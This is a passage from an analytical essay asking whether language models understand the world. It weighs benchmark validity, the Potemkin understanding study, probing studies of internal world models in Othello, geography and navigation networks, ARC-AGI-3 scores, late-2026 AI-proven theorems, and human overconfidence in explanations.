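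A factual test isn't open to that trick, since its questions have right answers. But Sühr and colleagues point out a related problem with MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. It has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, so if every question counts equally, a gain of 10 percentage points in law would offset a loss of 58 in chemistry. Extra training on legal questions would raise the overall score, but it would be odd to say it had raised the model's general intelligence.

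Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as good students do well across subjects. In models, however, the common cause may simply be the amount of computing used in pretraining, which depends on the model's size and the amount of text. Whether or not that amounts to intelligence, it weakens the inference from broad knowledge to general ability, because a correlation among tests that all reward reading can't show that models are good at anything else.

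Sühr and colleagues therefore want tests designed for AI and built around the ways models differ from each other. Such tests could use methods that are impossible with people, such as putting the same question to the same model with the answers in a different order, or training every model on a task beforehand so that none has an unfair head start. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) likewise lists the use of benchmarks meant for humans among five assumptions that may hold research back. Tests designed for AI would be hard to calibrate, however, because calibration requires a representative sample of a population, and it is unclear what that would be for models, since thousands of them descend from a few originals.

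We also couldn't use tests made only for AI to determine whether a model understands the world better than most people do, because that comparison needs a scale that applies to both. Such tests are more useful for finding out what a model can do. A failure of invariance doesn't change the fact that a model answered more questions correctly, but it undermines the inference from that fact to a claim about understanding.

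### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues approach the same problem by looking at mistakes. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts statements and examples into valid and invalid. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each item x either 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of all interpretations, right or wrong, that people might have, and F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

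A keystone set S is a smallest set of items for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers. Keystones are also a valid test for models if models can misunderstand the concept only in the ways that people do. When a model answers the keystones correctly but still misunderstands the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to Russia.

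| Interpretation | Accepts "5-7-5" as the definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | no | no | yes |
| Model with potemkin understanding | yes | yes | yes |

If every person fit one of the first two rows, asking for the definition would be enough to show which one. But it would not reveal the problem with the model in the third row, which gives the right definition and then accepts a poem that breaks it.

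The framework is mathematically sound, but it doesn't establish which questions are keystones for real people. Mancoridis and colleagues use definitions, because we trust that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. But Feynman's students could state Brewster's law and didn't recognise a case of it, so the definition was not a keystone for them. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes the same objection, that students memorise definitions to pass exams.

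### What the Potemkin study found

The first experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). Mancoridis and colleagues then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to judge whether examples were real instances of the concept, generate an instance that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

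The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

The 0.55 is twice the models' actual error rate of about 27.5%. Blind guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give a guesser a score of 1. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the doubled figure is the share of questions on which it guessed. The LessWrong post's complaint that doubling makes the numbers look bigger is fair, but the post also wrongly halves the figures for generating and editing, which were never doubled. Models failed 40% of those tasks.

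The results vary by subject in ways the totals don't show. In game theory, every example that Gemini 2.0 generated failed. But some of these tasks were fiddly, such as making a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still get the table wrong. On psychological biases, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples but got 31% of the classifications wrong.

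Those classifications covered posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias, such as catastrophizing, and the majority's answer was treated as correct even when they split two to one. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong were probably reasonable disagreements, since it would be strange if a model could produce the biases perfectly but not recognise them.

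Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding. They also tried a stricter test, which a model passed only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on other examples than those that had only needed to give a correct definition. This is a better reason for concern than the headline figures, because most teachers would accept a correct definition and a few correct uses as a sign of understanding.

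The researchers also checked whether models were consistent. Each model wrote examples and counterexamples of a concept, then classified them in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the average was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored only 0.03. So some models seemed to apply different rules on different occasions, unlike the believer in 5-8-5 haikus, who consistently applies one mistaken rule.

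A second procedure needed no human graders. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its answers in a fresh conversation. It also produced subtly wrong versions of the answers and graded those. In one example, a model wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, but the model later graded it as incorrect.

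The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues again doubled, to 0.62. They call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects a good answer, it has misunderstood something as a grader, and if it rightly rejects a bad one, it misunderstood something when answering. The figure is a lower bound because it leaves out cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it. This reasoning works only if every question the model wrote has a clear answer. The instructions also told the grader to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a careless phrase in a good answer could count as a failure to understand. The argument also makes only the 31% a lower bound, not the doubled figure.

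### Nobody gave people the same test

A more basic gap in the study is that people never took the test. Economics students and psychologists wrote or labelled examples, but nobody measured how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues address whether the tasks were too hard for people only by presenting a selection of mistakes that they think someone who understood the concept would not make. Selected examples can't settle that question. One of the 32 concepts is accismus, which means pretending to refuse something you want, and many people who had just learned that definition might struggle to write an example as a dialogue that involves friendship and includes the word "gravity".

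Ivanova's *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (2024) recommends testing people on exactly the same questions as the model, in the same wording, if this has not already been done. Assumptions about what people can do are often wrong. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from chance. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people on average rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

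A model that scored 70% on these benchmarks might look deficient, even though it would be doing about as well as a person. Most of the nine test taste or judgement, so we can learn little from them about factual questions. They are much more like the Reddit posts in the Potemkin study, where a human score would have been especially useful.

The results also describe models that stronger ones have since replaced. Other failures to connect facts, such as the reversal curse, shrank a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and this one very likely has too. The size of any remaining gap between defining and using a concept matters for the argument, because a gap of a few points would resemble ordinary human error. The safest conclusion is that models of 2024 could often define a concept that they could not reliably use, so a correct definition was weaker evidence of understanding in them than in a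 typical person.

### When a failure is not a lack of understanding

Tests designed for people may also underestimate a model's abilities. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily see that a model can pass a test without the relevant ability, but are slow to see that it can fail despite having it. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a lack of ability, when something else about the test may have caused it.

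In one of their cases, researchers had found that people beat models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

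A model's score also depends on how much processing it does before answering. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations as many times as a researcher chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With only a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks". With more, it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is correct. A researcher who had stopped early would have concluded that the model couldn't work out which object had to fit inside the other.

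Such obstacles make failure weaker evidence that someone lacks an ability, just as wide reading makes success weaker evidence that they have it. Suppose a test-taker is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If 5% of people with the ability fail the test and 90% of people without it do, a failure lowers the odds that the test-taker has the ability from even to 1 to 18. If an awkward format makes 45% of people with the ability fail, a failure lowers the odds only to 1 to 2.

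A defender of models could explain away any failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute that raises this problem. Models did well at analogies between strings of letters but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without tools. People also have to count, though it seems to trouble them less, particularly if they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. An explanation of this kind needs evidence, and Lampinen's is convincing because the failure went away when he removed the suspected obstacle.

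### Does it matter if the process is different?

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is treating any difference from the human way of doing something as a sign that the model can't really do it. In their example, a system that has memorised a table of sums is another LOOK-UP and can't add, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no person has ever used that method.

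Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, puts much more weight on how an answer is produced. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (*Scientific American*, 2026), he argues that models often match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never seen a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. In one experiment, his group asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but the people referred to facts, past events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, such as which words tend to occur together.

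The models' written justifications are fairly weak evidence about how they reached their ratings. Both people and models can give a justification that differs from the process behind their judgement. A model also has no experience of its own to cite, so its justifications would look different from people's even if its judgement were excellent. Quattrociocchi goes further and says that a model cannot represent truth or check its output against the world. The experiments he describes don't test whether a model represents truth, and a model with a search tool can at least check a claim against other sources.

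Still, he is very likely right that the process differs from a person's. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which do as well as people, from human-like ones, which have similar patterns of errors and uncertainty. Quattrociocchi's results, taken at face value, show that models are not human-like. They don't show whether the models judge news sources well or understand anything about news.

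A model's way of reaching answers does matter, if it works in fewer situations than a person's. Tests built from Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, are an example. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. Ivanova describes a check in which researchers removed the trophy and the suitcase, leaving "doesn't fit into because it's too large". Nothing in the remaining words should favour either answer, but across such sentences models still chose the right one more often than chance. Part of their success therefore came from associations between words. When other researchers built a larger test and filtered out questions that such associations could solve, models' scores fell substantially. Association was a poor method because it failed on harder questions, and it would be just as poor if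 people used it.

How much the process behind an answer matters also depends on what understanding is. The process matters in its own right only on the view that understanding requires an internal representation of how things work, and that representation need not match a person's.

Quattrociocchi's example of the doctor is persuasive mostly because the doctor knows bodies only through text. In his memoir, Feynman recalls telling a Brazilian audience that their education system taught no science, then mentioning a good physicist who had come through it. The physicist explained that he had studied during the war, when the professors had left the university, and had learned everything by reading alone. Reading was evidently enough to teach him physics, but he had also seen sunlight on water. Melanie Mitchell's premise is that reading can't be enough for a machine exposed only to language, and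 a difference in process between machines and people doesn't establish this.

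## Can models do things that recall of text would not explain?

In late 2026, models proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, so the proofs were not in any text the models had read. Researchers have also found representations of a game board, of where places are and of when things happened in networks trained only to predict text or moves. These results are strong evidence against the claim that models only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence about how well models understand the physical and social world, partly because some networks make excellent predictions from representations that are badly wrong.

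### A board the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, you have to know the colour of the discs on the board, and those colours keep changing.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, with nothing to indicate that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that discs have colours. After training, the move the network ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening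 moves still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

To find out whether the network represented the board, they used a probe. The probe is a second, much smaller network that takes the first one's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and classifies each square as empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from training.

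A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Partway through a calculation, they changed the activations until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the calculation continue. If the network uses the representation, its predictions should then fit the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the new predictions differed from the altered board's legal moves by 0.12 moves on average, while the predictions made before the change differed by 2.68. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have been in the training data.

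*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to something nearby that starts calling out moves for your game of Othello, nearly all of them legal. If you then found two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your board, you would conclude that the caller was following the game. The intervention is like moving one of the seeds and hearing the calls change.

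Later work strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated probe because, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains, the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. With those labels a linear probe works, and simple arithmetic on the activations can control the moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them recovered the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

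### Places, dates and a two-step answer

Othello has a small board and exact rules, so the result might not carry over to ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, which had learned from text alone, represents where places are. They gave the largest version the names of nearly 40,000 places and fitted a probe that computed each place's latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations. On places left out of the fitting, the probe's R² was 0.91. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average.) R² was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of which are obscure.

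The map may come partly from the probe rather than the network. If the network only represented which country each place was in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every town in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by withholding whole countries from the probe's training data. Normally, about 7% of the other predictions landed nearer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place did. For withheld countries this rose to 16%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The probe tended to put these countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has learned a map in coordinates of its own, which seems fair.

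Their clearest intervention was on a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2, whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding that neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. For place, they showed only that switching off certain neurons made some predictions worse, such as "Europe" after a phrase about one of the continent's oldest cities.

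These results bear on Melanie Mitchell's premise that a machine exposed only to language can't understand the world. Texts mention Lyon alongside Grenoble more often than alongside Osaka, and training apparently turned millions of such patterns into something like a map. The network acquired this representation through wide reading, so its wide reading is no reason to doubt that the representation exists. But coordinates are a small part of understanding a place. Gurnee and Tegmark describe them as a basic ingredient of a world model and only conjecture that the network has a fuller one.

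Connecting facts requires more than storing them in an orderly way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, seems to require two steps, but a model could also have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the stand-in, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The stand-in is only an approximation, so they tested these steps in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming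 a capital made it produce words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California in the middle step should not have made it answer with California's capital. But Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses a direct link alongside the two-step route, as many Texans probably do.

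The same method suggested that the model plans ahead. When it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the line began, and changing them changed the word at the end. But these examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined, and they say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case shows that a language model can connect two facts internally, but not how often models do so. Sometimes they fail to, as in the reversal curse.

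### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can predict almost perfectly and still have a poor representation of what it is predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

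The main experiment used the streets of Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, worked out the shortest routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. Then they trained a network on 2.9 million of these lists. Given new pairs of start and end points, the network produced the shortest route 97% of the time. Its next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in 91% of cases. By the standards of the early Othello work, these results showed that the network had learned the map.

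Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same final destination. A driver with a coherent map would see the same ways to continue after either route. On a measure where 1 means complete agreement, the network scored 0.10. A second network, trained on 91 million random routes, scored 0.50. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by this second network's directions, they had to include streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a much more accurate map, so occasional slips don't explain these flaws.

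The faults mattered when the network had to take detours. During some trips, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66% for the network trained on shortest routes. At 10% of turns, it fell to 6%.

A rough calculation shows how bad this is. The training lists averaged about 41 items, or 38 turns once the start, destination and end marker are removed. The chance that a trip of 38 turns meets at least one detour is:

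1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%

About a third of trips included a detour and about a third failed, which suggests that the network failed on nearly every trip with a detour. A person who knew the city would turn round or take the next street.

The network trained on random routes did far better, with 93% of its trips still valid when half of its turns were replaced. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games represented the board much more coherently than one trained on championship games, which failed immediately when given detours. Expert games and shortest routes leave most possible positions unvisited, so a network can predict those games and routes well without representing the other positions. Variety in training also helped language models use the facts they had learned.

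These networks were small and trained only on directions or moves. Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and not the other, and it scored 0.21 on the measure of agreement. It could solve the puzzle without consistently tracking what the clues implied, much as models in the Potemkin study could define concepts they misapplied. No people took the seating test, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

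### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Prediction and explanation also came apart in the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained why they are, with a law that also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses can't solve:

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

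Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The network predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on examples of the force on planets, to predict the force elsewhere. A network that represented Newton's mechanics should have needed little further training, but this one predicted the force poorly. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, because a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

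The network had plainly not learned one general law of force. But this may have had more to do with how the researchers set it up than with what such networks can learn. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received positions in an awkward form. The researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network had to discover from scratch that neighbouring intervals were close together, and it had only partly done so. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise in training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Probes then gave these R² values:

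| Positions the network could use | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long history, the network had learned something close to Kepler's account. It represented the ellipse and continued the curve. With only two positions it couldn't fit an ellipse, so it had to work out how the planet was accelerating. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly:

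r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network already has the two positions, so a is the only thing left to find.

This reply shows that a network of this type can represent force, and that one which doesn't may still represent something true about orbits. It doesn't fully answer the original criticism. Liu and colleagues supplied an important piece of physics when they limited the network to two positions. Networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler. Their probes also show only that the information is present, while the earlier study tested whether a network would use it for a new problem.

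That test gave a mixed result for Othello as well. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The networks seemed to have kept as much information about the board as they needed to predict moves. Even so, learning to predict moves helped with other tasks. A network trained this way could learn to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same network without that training.

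### Puzzles with unknown rules

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is designed to make prior reading useless. Each puzzle is a small interactive world with no instructions, so the player has to act, see what happens, and work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that at launch, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. This was good evidence that the models of the time, which knew far more facts than any person, were much worse than people at learning something new.

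Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

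Recall of text can't explain these scores the way it explains trivia scores, because the model has to discover the rules of each world by playing. Practice might explain part of the rise, because a model trained on thousands of similar games will have good habits, such as trying each control once. People who play many puzzle games improve in the same way, and we don't usually take their improvement as evidence that they don't understand the puzzles.

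The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores is harder to interpret. The adapted setup may have removed an obstacle unrelated to the puzzles, as Lampinen's examples did for nested sentences, or it may have done some of the work for the model. The standard score is safer to rely on, and it still puts Astra below what people can do collectively, though no longer far below.

### Proofs that nobody had written

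The mathematical results of late 2026 are better evidence still, because there was no answer anywhere to recall. One of them is easy to explain with a table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, then:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger square tables, both quantities add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of those products a minus sign. Suppose each row is a worker and each column is a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 where they can't. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. For two workers who can both do both jobs, the permanent is 2 and the determinant is 0.

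A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, far too many to add up one by one. You can avoid this for the determinant because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged. You can therefore turn everything below the diagonal into zeros and multiply the numbers on the diagonal, which takes a few thousand operations. This method doesn't work for the permanent, because adding a multiple of one row to another can change it. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had wanted to know whether some other method could compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

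On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), fellow computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Someone who had read widely could have guessed the conclusion, because most specialists already believed it, but nobody had proved it. A proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones no one has thought of, so trying examples can't produce one. If an article had already contained a proof, specialists would not have spent more than four decades looking for one. The models also could not have succeeded with text that merely sounds like a proof, because both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical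 step and rejects any argument with a gap.

The next day OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make with the flour and oven time it has. Mathematicians already had efficient methods, but the number of steps they could guarantee depended on how many digits the numbers had. The new algorithm removes that dependence. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts, who researches such algorithms, calls this one of the field's two big open problems. A lucky guess would not have helped, because the answer is a method.

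On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, much as a turning globe keeps its axis in place. The paper gives a transformation that doesn't, so the answer is no. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

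### "They know so much and discover nothing"

These results show that models had made discoveries by December 2026, which answers an older objection to the idea that they understand anything. It held that a person who had memorised most of medicine and mathematics would surely notice connections that no specialist could see, but models had memorised that much and discovered nothing, so their knowledge must be inert. The objection had some force when models failed to combine two facts unless they wrote down the intermediate step.

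A defender of the objection could not plausibly say that the models searched blindly through possible proofs until a checker accepted one. If each step of a 50-step proof offered only ten sensible options, there would be 10⁵⁰ proofs to try, and no computer could get through more than a tiny fraction of them. Something has to pick out the promising steps. A mathematician's sense of which approach might work is largely a learned habit, so describing this selection as a set of learned habits does not show that there is no understanding behind it.

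A system that could only repeat its reading would have almost no chance of producing these proofs, so they rule that explanation out. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the system reads widely and also searches skilfully. Whether such a system understands mathematics depends on the definition. If understanding includes drawing new consequences from what one knows, as it does here, then proving a theorem that defeated specialists for decades is about the clearest example possible. Someone who also requires a particular kind of internal representation would need evidence from inside the model, and nobody has traced one of these proofs the way Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas answer.

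We also don't know how often the models fail, because the companies announce the problems their models solve without listing all the ones they attempted. The model that settled the invariant subspace problem was an internal one, so the result doesn't necessarily extend to every chatbot that does well at trivia.

That models have discovered nothing new was always a strange objection to raise when comparing them with most people. Most people have never proved a new theorem or found a cure, and we don't conclude from this that they lack understanding.

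### How far this carries over to the physical and social world

Mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that learns from text. The definitions contain everything relevant to a problem, and software can check the answer, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of automatically marked problems. No program can check in the same way whether a shelf will hold or a joke will hurt someone's feelings. A model could therefore be very good at drawing consequences from definitions and still be poor at judging which facts about a real situation matter.

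The computational linguist Shalom Lappin takes roughly this view. His *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of men playing soccer. Models do well on sentences like those they trained on, but their scores fall quickly on other kinds. Lappin concludes that they are recognising patterns instead of reasoning more deeply, and sees similar signs in tests of planning and of interpreting complex images. The fall in scores shows a real weakness, but his conclusion is too broad to fit models that proved VP ≠ VNP five months after the June 2026 review. A narrower conclusion, that models reason less reliably about everyday situations than about mathematics, is still plausible.

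A small test by Vafa and colleagues shows the difference between knowing a physical law and using it. They gave three strong models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun. For ten of the positions, the list also gave an "outcome", and the models had to fill in the rest. The outcome was the strength of the gravitational force, but the instructions didn't mention that.

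In the example they print, the planet at one point has coordinates (−26.06, −7.01), with the sun at the origin, and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is about 728.3. If the outcome follows Newton's law, multiplying the two should give the same number everywhere in the orbit:

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 ≈ 0.0212

At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the missing outcome should be:

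0.0212 ÷ 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

The ten known values are enough to check the rule, and the rest is arithmetic, but most of the models' predictions across the five solar systems tested were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they resemble Feynman's students, who knew Brewster's law but didn't think of it when they looked at the bay. Writing out 450 numbers is tedious, though, and many people who learned the law at school would not have recognised it here either. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, and one of them might well pass this test.

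Everyday physics is a different skill, which people pick up as infants without any formulas. In June 2025 Meta introduced IntPhys 2, a test with pairs of videos that are alike until something physically impossible happens in one of them. People score close to 100%. V-JEPA 2, which Meta had trained on huge amounts of video, did little better than chance in many of the conditions. V-JEPA 2 isn't a language model, and its result shows that a lack of visual experience can't be the whole reason machines find everyday physics hard.

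The evidence about the social world is mostly indirect. Models' predictions about the climate survey suggest that they can distinguish what people think from what others believe they think. Lappin describes an experiment that points the other way, in which people and five models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. On a combined measure of coherence, which included whether characters persist through the story, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. Lappin suggests that this may reflect deeper understanding in the human stories. The evidence for that is weak, because the gap is small and a story can keep the same characters throughout without showing any insight into them.

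## Do people understand the world better than the models that outscore them?

Most people probably don't understand many subjects better than the models that outscore them. They struggle to explain how the things they use every day work, and many keep their misconceptions about physics even after a course that contradicts them. But people easily beat the models of 2023 and 2024 on some very simple questions, and they have practical abilities that a quiz doesn't measure.

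### People overrate what they can explain

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of how well people think they understand everyday things. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

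Participants also re-rated their understanding along the way. The philosopher Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that their ratings dropped strongly and many were shocked by how little they knew. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimated drop of 0.49 standard deviations in two of the experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average later rating would fall at about the 31st percentile of the earlier ratings.

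Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. Ylikoski reports some of Keil's reasons. You can check whether you know the capital of Peru by trying to say it, but an explanation has no obvious end, so it is hard to tell whether yours is complete. People also rarely have to give explanations, and they may mistake what they could learn by looking at an object for something they already know. So people's confidence that they understand something better than a chatbot does is least reliable for questions about how things work.

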